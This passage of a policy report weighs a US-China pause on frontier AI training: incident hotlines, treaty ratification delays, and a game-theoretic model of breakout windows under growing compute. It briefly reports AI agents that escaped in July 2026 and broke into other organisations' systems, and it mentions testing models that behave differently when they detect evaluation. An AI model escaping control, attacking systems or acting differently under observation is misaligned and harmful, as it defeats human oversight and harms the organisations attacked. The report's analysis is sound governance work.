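The first three steps are the easiest, because a government gives up little by taking them and can quickly reverse them by cancelling a meeting or ignoring a call. The fourth step, declaring compute, is harder to reverse, because a country cannot take back the location of a secret data centre once its rival knows it. The next step, a limit on compute, costs companies money. Fast progress over the next few months, with a working hotline and a joint paper on testing, would therefore be little evidence of whether either government would accept the fourth step.

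Other countries have gone further on testing. Members of the institutes' network, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, have jointly put the same questions to the same models and compared the results. They found that small differences in method could change a model's score. China is not a member of the network. It would be useful to know how much American and Chinese testers would disagree about one openly available model, because a conditional pause would depend on their agreeing about much more worrying ones.

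Governments do not have to take the steps in order. The staged plan by Scher and colleagues puts a joint declaration and chip tracking before secure channels between officials, but the US and China have started with a channel. Governments could also skip a step. Satellites can find very large data centres, as they could count missile silos for SALT I, so two frightened governments might cap the largest sites before agreeing on a register of smaller ones.

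### Why many observers expect no deal

Before the Washington summit, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that narrower cooperation on the worst dangers was possible. Oliver Guest gives a more hopeful 40% chance of serious negotiations, but his estimate assumes that officials and the public in both countries are already alarmed. Washington is not yet that alarmed. If there is an even chance that both countries become alarmed, Guest's estimate implies about a 20% chance of serious negotiations by that route. The chance of an agreement is lower, since the talks could fail.

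Chip export controls are probably the most concrete obstacle. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China. The most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese companies can now buy is the H200, which requires a licence and is well behind Nvidia's newest. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new restrictions also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power.

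The controls make a pause less likely. They widen the American lead that a halt would freeze, and their timing in November gave China fresh evidence that Washington wants to keep it behind. The United States also already has a way to slow China without slowing itself. Bessent thinks Chinese chip makers are probably many years behind, and an American official who believes that has little reason to trade the lead for a treaty.

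Relaxing the controls may not be much of an incentive for China, because Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. Bessent attributes this to their effort to build their own chips. If China does not want the chips it can already buy, Washington would have to offer better ones, which it least wants China to have. Such an offer would make sense only with inspections of how China used the chips.

Another difficulty is the view that the danger comes mainly from who has the AI. In November, Bessent called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. On this view, a pause for both sides would weaken the defence. Amodei refuses a general pause for a similar reason. A Chinese official could reason the same way about American models, especially after a year in which American AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

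Existing channels between the United States and China have also failed during disputes. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear weapons because the United States was selling arms to Taiwan. An AI hotline could fail in the same way when the two governments most need it.

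Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Washington and Moscow negotiated SALT I while both were racing to build missiles, so a race does not rule out serious talks. Tighter chip controls also give China more to gain from having them lifted. And Trump has changed course on chips before. His administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and later that year agreed to sales of the more powerful H200.

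### What early steps can do without trust

Warnings about incidents can be useful even between governments that deeply distrust each other. If the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 had attacked a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether the American government had ordered the attack, and they might have retaliated before they found out. A prompt American warning could have included the addresses the agents were using and a way to block them. Chinese engineers could have checked that information against their own records within minutes, without relying on American assurances.

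The Cold War offers good precedents. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, during which some messages had taken hours to arrive. In 1972 they signed an agreement on incidents at sea, under which their navies stopped pointing guns at each other's ships and signalled before dangerous manoeuvres. The two navies went on preparing to fight each other, but they kept to the agreement reasonably well because neither wanted a collision to start a war.

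AI incidents are harder to define than collisions. A company may not notice for weeks that its agents have attacked someone, and its government may find out even later. Each government would also have an incentive to keep quiet about an incident that revealed a new capability. A useful channel would need written examples of what to report, a deadline for reporting it, and probably a domestic rule that companies tell their own government first. The two countries could write these terms without mentioning compute.

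Shared work on testing also needs less trust than it might seem, because neither country would have to hand over model weights. American and Chinese engineers could exchange methods for checking whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, and each country could run the tests domestically on its own models. Some methods should stay secret, though, because a detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may itself be a partial guide to building one.

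Scientists have already had some of these conversations unofficially. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, prominent Chinese and Western researchers agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or help to design weapons of mass destruction. Their governments could use such a list to start deciding what to test for. They would still have to agree on what to do when a model failed, which is where the disagreement over limits would begin.

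Supporters of a pause have some reason to worry that modest steps will replace larger ones. Two presidents can announce a dialogue at every summit for years while their countries' companies train much larger models. The best early evidence of more serious progress would be named offices at each end of the incident channel, an agreed list of incidents to report, and a first warning that one government sent before the other had noticed anything wrong.

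## How long is the delay between signing an agreement and enforcing it?

Major treaties have taken from two months to more than seven years after signature to become binding, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is still not in force after thirty years. The fastest needed approval from only two or three governments. The United States and China could plausibly bring a compute pause into force within six months to a year of signing it, if the US Senate or Congress cooperated. Inspections could start within weeks of that, but only if the inspectors were already trained.

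### Where the time goes

After signing a treaty, each government has to ratify it, and the treaty enters into force only once enough governments have done so to meet its conditions. Countries also have to pass any laws they need to apply the rules at home, and an organisation has to hire and train inspectors. Some of these steps can happen at the same time.

The Chemical Weapons Convention was delayed at most of these steps. Governments began signing it in January 1993, but it needed 65 ratifications, and Hungary supplied the 65th at the end of October 1996. The text then required a 180-day wait, so the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. The United States had ratified it four days earlier, and Russia followed in November. The signatories had set up a preparatory commission in The Hague in 1993, so inspectors were ready and made their first visits in June 1997.

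Inspections of American companies then had to wait for national legislation. Congress did not pass the act that let inspectors into private chemical plants until October 1998, and the government took another 14 months to write the regulations. Inspectors first visited American companies in May 2000, three years after the convention took effect. A pause on AI would apply mostly to private companies, so it could face the same delay. The Chinese government could probably order its companies to cooperate much sooner, but it might well refuse to admit inspectors before the United States did, in which case inspections in both countries would have to wait for Congress.

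Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country that has signed a treaty should not defeat its purpose before it enters into force, but the country doesn't yet have to keep the treaty's limits. For many treaties, the only harm from this gap is delay. But a compute pause would also give every developer a reason to finish its largest training runs before the ban took effect.

### Seven treaties after signature

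The INF Treaty abolished American and Soviet medium-range land-based missiles. The Kyoto Protocol set emission limits for industrialised countries, while the Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target. In the table, the delay for both climate agreements starts on the day governments adopted the text, because signing opened a few months later.

| Agreement | Signed or adopted | In force | Delay | Ratifications needed | First inspections |
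|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | October 1963 | 2 months | United States, Soviet Union and Britain | None; countries detect tests from outside |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | March 1970 | 20 months | The same three, plus 40 others | From 1972, when Finland's inspection agreement took effect |
| INF Treaty | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6 months | United States and Soviet Union | July 1988 |
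| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | April 1997 | 4 years 3 months | Any 65 countries | June 1997 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | September 1996 | Not in force | 30 years so far | 44 named countries | Not allowed until it is in force |
| Kyoto Protocol | December 1997 | February 2005 | 7 years 2 months | 55 countries, with 55% of industrialised countries' emissions | Expert reviews from 2007 |
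| Paris Agreement | December 2015 | November 2016 | 11 months | 55 countries, with 55% of world emissions | None; first progress reports due December 2024 |

The number of ratifications required explains only part of the delay. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement both needed ratification by 55 countries and by countries responsible for 55% of emissions, but Kyoto took almost eight times as long to enter into force. Kyoto's 55% counted only industrialised countries' 1990 emissions, of which the United States produced 36% and Russia 17%. After President Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the remaining countries could not reach 55% without Russia, which did not ratify until late 2004. No single country had that much power over the Paris Agreement, which also required less of each government.

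The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has the most demanding condition for entry into force. It takes effect 180 days after the last of 44 listed countries ratifies it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. These are the countries that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, Russia and China, among others, did not want to be bound unless India, Pakistan and Israel were too. The Geneva negotiations required consensus but ended in August 1996 without it, so governments took the text to the UN General Assembly, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026).

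A declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counts 187 signatures and 178 ratifications, including 35 of the 44 countries that must all ratify before the treaty enters into force. Tonga ratified in July 2026 (CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*), but it is not one of the 44. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* lists the nine missing countries. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but are not currently ratifiers, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia's withdrawal of its ratification in 2023 raised the number from eight to nine. North Korea alone can therefore keep the treaty out of force.

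Negotiators accept that risk because a country that stops alone may lose out to those that carry on. Diallo (2014) argues in *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds* that demanding conditions protect against such free riders. A government loses little by banning torture before its neighbours do, and only one of the 21 human rights treaties in this student paper's sample of 74 required particular countries or groups to ratify.

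The text of a compute pause agreement would almost certainly require both the United States and China to ratify it before it took effect. Each additional country whose ratification was required could block the agreement. It would be safer for the agreement to take effect once those two have ratified it and for others to join later, though the countries that control chip supplies would have to cooperate from the beginning.

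The United States and China could also wait indefinitely for each other to ratify. Many observers think China has not ratified the test ban because the United States has not. Governments can avoid this by joining a treaty on the same day. Reagan and Gorbachev exchanged the INF Treaty's ratification documents in Moscow on 1 June 1988, and Presidents Obama and Xi joined the Paris Agreement together in September 2016.

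### Why governments ratify slowly

The largest study of this delay, *Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson, 2011), covers 2,595 treaties that protect foreign investors, each signed by two countries between 1959 and 2007. It counts the months from signing until both countries had ratified. About half of the treaties were in force within two years, but more than a fifth were still not in force at the end of the period, including one that France and Chad had signed in 1960.

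These treaties are useful for research because their texts are so similar. If one takes a month to enter into force and another takes ten years, the reason probably lies in the countries rather than the wording. Haftel and Thompson estimated how each feature of a pair of countries changed the chance that a pending treaty would enter into force in the next month. They scored each country's ratification procedure from 0 (no legislative approval needed) to 3 (more than a simple majority needed), and used the higher of the two countries' scores for each treaty.

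Legislatures had a large effect on the delay. Haftel and Thompson's model predicts that almost all treaties will be in force within five years if neither government needs legislative approval, but only about half will be if one of them needs majorities in two chambers. The United States is in the hardest category because two thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty. In China, a standing committee approves treaties and is very unlikely to reject the leadership's wishes, so American politics would probably determine the length of the delay.

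Broader checks on a government, such as courts and coalition partners, also slowed ratification. The model predicts that 50% of treaties take effect within five years where these checks are weak and 25% where they are strong. Both figures look too low, since at least 70% of all the treaties in the data took effect that quickly, so the comparison between them is more believable than either figure alone.

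Countries that vote alike at the United Nations ratified faster, which is another bad sign for the United States and China. Pairs of countries also ratified faster when the smaller of their two economies was large, and when both had a good record of ratifying earlier treaties. Democracy helped slightly, perhaps because a foreign government can see more easily what a democratic legislature will accept. Haftel and Thompson found in interviews that failures to ratify usually surprise the negotiators. For example, the United States and Russia signed an investment treaty in 1992, and the Senate approved it quickly, but the Russian parliament never did.

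Politicians may oppose ratifying a treaty for reasons unrelated to its content. In 2010, Republican senators held up New START, a nuclear treaty with Russia, as part of a wider strategy against President Obama. A leader may also sign a treaty among many countries for the credit, with no intention of ratifying it, and hope that another country takes the blame when it fails.

*Wait 'til next year?* (Irish, 2013) similarly concludes from the Law of the Sea treaties that earlier research overestimated the influence of leaders and underestimated that of legislators and ratification rules. A president's support would therefore not be enough for a pause. Neither American party is likely to hold two thirds of the Senate, so a formal treaty would need votes from both.

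An older study of environmental treaties, Korula's *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain* (1992), complicates this account. It found that European countries took an average of 4.2 years to bring 61 treaties into effect. Communist countries, whose parliaments approved whatever they were given, were about as slow as Western ones. Korula suggests that rival interests within the bureaucracy, rather than parliaments, caused the delay. The sample included only seven communist countries, so this evidence is much weaker than Haftel and Thompson's. Still, Chinese ministries and chip makers could also delay a compute agreement behind the scenes.

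The atmospheric treaties Korula studied, which had received more attention from scientists, campaigners and the press, took 2.5 years on average, half as long as those on rivers and the sea. Countries whose people worried more about climate change ratified environmental treaties faster, while those whose people worried more about local drinking water ratified them more slowly. If the same is true of AI, public fear of losing control of it would help a pause more than anger about a nearby data centre. But these correlations come from about 14 countries and may reflect wealth as much as opinion.

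Both studies probably understate the delay for a pause, because investment treaties rarely make the news and Korula left out treaties that had not entered into force. Haftel and Thompson expect agreements that require larger changes to meet more resistance.

### The same delay in AI laws

The Council of Europe's AI convention has been open for signature since September 2024 but is not yet in force. It takes effect about three months after five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members (BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, in the Dutch government's treaty database. That ratification came from the European Union in May 2026, but the EU is not a Council of Europe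 member, so all three member ratifications are still needed. The convention stops no training runs and costs companies fairly little, so its slow progress seems to come more from lack of urgency than from opposition.

National and European laws need no foreign ratification, yet they too leave a gap between approval and enforcement.

| Law | Approved | When duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | Bans on some uses from February 2025; high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 |
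| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027; yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The EU had planned to apply its rules for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, from August 2026. In July 2026, days before they were due to apply, it published an amendment that postponed them (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The delay for stand-alone systems was 16 months. One reason, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies the technical standards before they have to meet the requirements. Standards bodies had not finished the standards in time.

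The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the postponement for a general pause on regulation, and the same amendment added new prohibitions. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, one prohibition takes effect in December 2026 and bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Companies had about four months to comply with it.

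Simple prohibitions have taken effect much faster than rules that depend on new standards or auditors. Illinois allows about a year and a half before its first audits, while California allowed three months for a law that mainly asked developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a simple prohibition, so a government could quickly impose it at home. Checking it properly requires agreed ways to count operations and people qualified to count them, so checking is more like the part of the AI Act that the EU had to postpone.

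### Two forecasts for an AI agreement

Oliver Guest gave a 70% chance that an agreement on dangerous training runs would be fully in force, or mostly followed informally, within six months of signature. Guest reasoned that frightened governments would not wait for the formalities and might start complying during the negotiations to show good faith. Guest expected that two more months of thought could have moved the estimate to anywhere between 40% and 80%.

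The Bristol AI Safety Centre's report restates the figure as a 70% chance that an agreement will have legal force within six months, which is a stronger claim because it leaves out informal compliance. The report adds 6 to 12 months for full oversight to begin working, or 1 to 3 months if companies cooperate and governments prepare. It relies partly on intuition and partly on how soon governments set up the bodies that oversee past treaties.

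Of the seven treaties in the table above, only the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the INF Treaty entered into force within six months of signing, the INF Treaty with a week to spare. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty arguably meets Guest's looser standard, since the five main nuclear powers had all stopped testing by the time they signed it.

American and Russian nuclear agreements give a similar result. Between 1972 and 2010, Washington and Moscow signed seven agreements limiting long-range or medium-range weapons, counting the two parts of SALT I as one. SALT I entered into force after four months and the INF Treaty after six. New START took ten months, the Moscow Treaty of 2002 took a year, and START I took more than three years, during which the Soviet Union broke up. SALT II and START II never entered into force, although both sides broadly kept to SALT II's limits until 1986. Three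 of the seven, including SALT II, meet Guest's standard.

Three in seven is 43%, near the bottom of Guest's range. Fear would improve the odds, as it probably did in 1963, when the Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty within two months of its signing and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. But Guest expected the main exception to be governments that would not stop without rigorous checks that took a long time to set up. The United States and China could easily be in that position, so 50% seems easier to defend than 70%.

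The Bristol report's shorter estimate fits past treaties better. Inspections began one month after the INF Treaty entered into force, about five weeks after the Chemical Weapons Convention did, and two months after New START did. But in all three cases, governments had used the wait for ratification to prepare. President Reagan set up an inspection agency in January 1988, four months before the Senate voted on the INF Treaty, and its teams practised at American sites. If an AI agreement entered into force much faster than these treaties did, its inspectors would have less time to train.

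The estimate of 6 to 12 months for full oversight has less support for private industry. Inspectors waited three years to visit American chemical companies, and in Guest's data richer countries took more than nine years on average to bring their nuclear inspection agreements into effect. The Bristol report also counts the founding of a body as progress, which can be misleading. Its examples include the commission for the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory to photograph military sites. The commission started work in 1992, the year governments signed the treaty, but the treaty didn't enter into force until 2002.

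### Starting before ratification

Governments can agree to provisional application, which means carrying out a treaty's terms before it enters into force. Korula gives the example of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governed much of world trade this way for more than forty years. Countries that signed a convention on air pollution in 1979 also decided to begin work at once, and they met every year and set up working groups well before it took effect in 1983.

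Inspections can begin within weeks if a state agrees to apply a treaty before it becomes binding, as Syria did in 2013. Its forces killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus that August, and the United States threatened to attack. In September Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreed to apply it provisionally. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, less than six weeks after the sarin attack and two weeks before the convention became binding on Syria. They came from an organisation that already had staff, equipment and procedures, which an AI agreement would lack. Syria also hid part of its programme and used sarin again in 2017, so the quick first visit did not ensure compliance.

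Provisional application has legal limits. An American president can carry out only what existing law allows, and may need a new act of Congress to stop a company's training run. A country can usually end provisional application by giving notice that it won't join the treaty. Governments have also learned to be careful about what they agree to apply provisionally. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay investors about $50 billion under an energy treaty that Russia had signed and applied provisionally but never ratified.

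A president can also avoid the Senate's two-thirds rule by making an executive agreement, either alone or with ordinary majorities in both chambers. Nixon used ordinary majorities for SALT I's freeze on missiles. Guest thought it at least 40% likely that an AI agreement would begin as something less formal than a treaty. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wasn't a treaty either, and its main limits took effect six months after negotiations ended, monitored by inspectors who already worked in Iran.

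A president can undo an agreement that a predecessor made without Congress. President Trump left the Iran deal in 2018 and has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement twice. China might hesitate to close its largest training projects in return for a promise that could end with the next election. A 1961 law also requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any American obligation to reduce or limit armaments in a militarily significant way. Opponents of a pause could argue in court that this law covers limits on frontier AI.

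Approval by both chambers of Congress would be a reasonable compromise. It requires only simple majorities unless a minority filibusters in the Senate, and the act approving the agreement could also give inspectors the right to enter private data centres.

Negotiators can also reduce how often they need ratification. Korula describes treaties that put technical standards in an annex, which a meeting of governments can revise without going back to their parliaments. Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the vote binds even those who opposed it. A compute threshold would need frequent changes as algorithms improve, so it belongs in such an annex. Legislatures may object to approving a limit they cannot see in advance, but they could set the range officials may choose from.

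Monitoring can begin before a treaty is in force. The nuclear test ban treaty is still not in force, but its monitoring organisation has built a worldwide network of more than 300 stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. CTBTO (2026), the organisation's annual report for 2025, credits the treaty and its verification system with a powerful norm against testing. But the organisation cannot demand an on-site inspection until the last of the 44 required countries ratifies. A preparatory body for AI could similarly start counting chips and training its staff, but it would need the host's consent to enter any data centre.

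### The testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The fastest option is for each country to stop on condition that the others do, and to negotiate the treaty afterwards. The nuclear powers tried this in 1958. The Soviet Union, which had just completed a series of tests, announced on 31 March that it would stop if the others did. The United States and Britain went ahead with tests they had planned. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American testing for a year once talks began on 31 October, and to renew the suspension each year if the talks made progress and inspections were being set up.

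All three countries hurried to test before the deadline, setting off 116 nuclear explosions in 1958, far more than in any earlier year. The Soviet Union exploded two more devices in the first days of November, after the talks had opened, but Eisenhower did not treat this as ending the arrangement. None of the three then tested a nuclear weapon for almost three years.

The governments that paused nuclear testing in 1958 never signed an agreement to do so. Each made its own announcement, with its own conditions, and no inspectors checked whether any of them complied. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. Khrushchev promised that the Soviet Union would not resume unless the West did. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The governments also had not settled exactly what counted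 as a test, and American scientists secretly carried out experiments with nuclear yields smaller than that of a pound of explosive.

The nuclear testing moratorium collapsed during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Khrushchev told Soviet scientists in July to prepare for new tests, while the Geneva talks were still going on. The Soviet government announced its decision at the end of August and exploded the first device on 1 September. More than 50 others followed by early November, including the largest bomb ever tested. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks, but needed almost eight months to resume atmospheric testing.

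The Soviet Union left the moratorium openly, after preparing while it still held, and the United States was slower to respond. AI developers could do the same during an informal pause on training by collecting data, writing code and building data centres, then starting an enormous run on the day the pause ended. Limits on those preparations, or at least inspectors who reported them, would give other countries time to react.

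The moratorium also weakened the American position in the negotiations, because for almost three years it gave the Soviet Union what it wanted: an end to testing without intrusive inspections. A government that disliked foreign inspectors in its data centres could likewise be content with an informal AI pause and let the treaty talks stall. Eisenhower originally offered a moratorium with a fixed term, renewable only if there was progress on inspections. Enforcing those terms would have dealt with this problem.

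Later moratoria have lasted much longer. Russia has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1990, the United States since 1992, and France and China since 1996. By then these countries had decades of test data and could study their weapons with computers, so they gave up less by stopping. These moratoria now look less secure. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. AI companies still gain a great deal from each larger training run, as the nuclear powers did from each series of tests in 1958. An informal AI pause would therefore probably be more useful as a bridge of several months to an inspected agreement than as a substitute for one.

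## Would a pause hold while computing power keeps growing?

A pause would stop companies from training larger models, but unless it also limited chips, companies could keep buying chips to serve customers. A country with more chips could build a forbidden model faster, so other countries would have less time to respond if it cheated. In one worked example, this shrinking response time makes a pause between two rivals too expensive to police after about a year and a half. That figure depends on the numbers assumed, but the response time shrinks under almost any of them. Better algorithms add to the problem by letting developers do more with the computation a treaty still allows.

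### A leader, a follower and a growing stock of chips

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between two countries, a leader in AI and a follower six months behind. The United States and China are the obvious candidates.

Compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling the compute spent on research only doubles its pace, so research capacity doubles once a year. Gan measures ability on a scale from 0, for AI that automates machine learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader would get from 0 to 1 in 18 months.

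The follower makes progress through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)

δ (delta) is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. In the example, δ is 10.6%, and borrowed ideas account for 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

If the leader halts, the follower has less to borrow as it gets closer, and it must cover the last stretch mostly with its own slower research. It therefore needs more than six months to catch up. In a simplified version where its own research runs at a constant speed *a* and the gap is *G*, the time to catch up is

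(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

δG/a is the ratio of the follower's borrowed progress to its own progress when the halt begins. If the ratio is 3.9 and δ is about 13%, the follower catches up in 12 months. In the full model, the follower's own research speeds up, so it can catch up in the same time with a lower δ.

Gan based the 12 months on judgement rather than data. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested a lag of four to eight months and roughly 12 months to catch up, and Gan chose δ to fit those estimates.

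Suppose both countries pause but continue safety research. The gap between their models stays the same, while their stocks of chips keep growing. A follower that broke the pause on the first day would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If it broke the pause after one year, it would need 8.61 months, and after two years, 5.74 months. In the main example, the leader can restart its own programme immediately, so it has the same amount of time to respond.

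### When checking costs more than the pause is worth

Gan gives each government a value for four outcomes.

| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond in time (B) | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause (C) | 2.5 |
| Both countries race (R) | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

The values come from simple assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth 4, split equally between the two countries unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause and 40% if both race. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's value, and development subtracts 0.8. The value to each country is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 for a joint pause and 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 for a race.

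Without monitoring, these values make the choice a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race. With monitoring, a country that cheats may lose its advantage, because the rival restarts and both end up racing. If inspectors discover breakouts at an average rate of *m* per month and the response window is *w* months, the chance that they discover one in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating stops being worthwhile when

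m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(B − R)/(C − R)] = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383

The symbol ξ (xi) measures how tempting a breakout is. Each country also has to pay for the monitoring, which costs 27 × m in the example. It will pay no more than it gains from a pause over a race, which is C − R = 1.5, so *m* can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. A pause can hold only if both conditions are met:

ξ/w ≤ (C − R)/cost of monitoring per unit

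The monitoring needed to deter a breakout must cost no more than either country gains from cooperating. With these numbers, the response window must be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Average time to discover a breakout | Would both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 31 months | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 27 months | Yes |
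| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 15 months | No |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for the inspectors.

At the start of this example, inspectors have only a 32% chance of discovering a breakout in time. That is enough to deter one, because a government would gain 0.7 if it succeeded and lose 1.5 if it were caught. But a government that broke out anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A cautious government might want a rival's chance of success to be below 10%, which would require *m* to be about 0.19 from the first day. That is more than three times the most either country would accept, so with these numbers a government that insisted on it could not get a pause.

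Passing Gan's test also doesn't guarantee a pause, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium. If each government expects the other to race, neither gains by stopping.

### What would move the date

Gan changed the assumptions one at a time, for a pause planned to last 36 months.

| Change to the example | Last month in which a pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
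| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never, even at the start |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never, even at the start |

Matched safety research helps because it makes a joint pause safer, and so more valuable to both sides. Gan estimates that it would cut the risk under a 36-month pause by about a third. In the example, this lowers the window needed from 6.89 to 5.44 months. The date of 31.8 for cheaper monitoring is where the calculation stops, because by then the pause would be due to end before a breakout could succeed.

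The cost of monitoring therefore matters about as much as the size of the lead. This is another reason to develop inspection tools early, since cheaper methods might make a pause affordable when today's would not. Even on the most favourable date in the table, a pause would have held for far less than the five years proposed in Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Governments planning a pause that long would have to keep tightening the checks or slow the growth in chips.

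The last row complicates negotiations with China. A follower with as many chips as the leader would rely on its own research and catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Offering China advanced chips in return for a pause would therefore move the two countries closer to the case where a pause can't start. If monitoring cost half as much, however, the window needed would fall to 3.45 months and a pause between them would become possible.

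### How much weight the date can bear

Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and sets the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the 18.9 months is not a forecast. The date also depends on the leader's chance of success. If the follower expects the leader to win 55% of the control in a race instead of 50%, the date moves to month 10.8.

The result depends even more on how dangerous racing is assumed to be. In the scenario behind the model, the danger is far higher than the 40% in the table of values. When Gan uses the scenario's figures, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than answer a breakout with a race that would probably be fatal. The follower knows this, so the leader's threat to restart can't deter it. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the pause can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the danger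 is assumed to be much lower, cooperation is worth so little that the pause can hold for only the first few days.

Gan also assumes that a breakout succeeds once the follower overtakes the leader's frozen model. A temporary lead might be decisive, for example if a government could use it to disable its rival's data centres. But if the leader restarted after the full 36 months, it would still reach the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. If only reaching the top first matters, a breakout by the follower is much less worrying.

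Gan's example is too optimistic because it leaves out false alarms and the military risk of revealing one's capabilities to a rival. It accounts for the money and staff that monitoring requires, but Coe and Vaynman consider the military risk the main obstacle to arms control.

The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than the date. The window shrinks because the number of chips grows while models stay the same, and this happens in every version of the example that has a window. In the same equations, the window would stop shrinking if the number of chips stopped growing. Doubling the length of the 18-month rise from 0 to 1 barely changes the date, moving it to month 19.1.

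### Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Gan's calculation counts chips, but developers also learn to get the same performance from less compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run at a fixed compute limit could match one that would have needed about 2.8 times as much compute a year earlier.

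Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the gains from better data and better model design. They paired public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public data sets from each year, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient overall, or 1.9 times as efficient each year. A treaty that restricted research into algorithms but ignored data would miss most of this gain.

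Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the 10²⁴ limit in the MIRI draft, so the rate could be quite different at the limit. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements do little in small runs and much more in large ones. Under a pause, developers could not test such improvements at full size or get their full benefit. The limit would then weaken more slowly than past progress at the frontier suggests.

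| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | What a 10²⁴ FLOP run would be worth after two years | Time until it is worth 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Patel and Han, small public models | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.6 years |
| 2.8 times | Epoch AI, 2024 | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.2 years |
| 10 times | Illustration of much faster research | 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 year |

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times their proposed limit. At Epoch AI's rate, a developer could match that model within the limit 16 months after its release, a date that has already passed.

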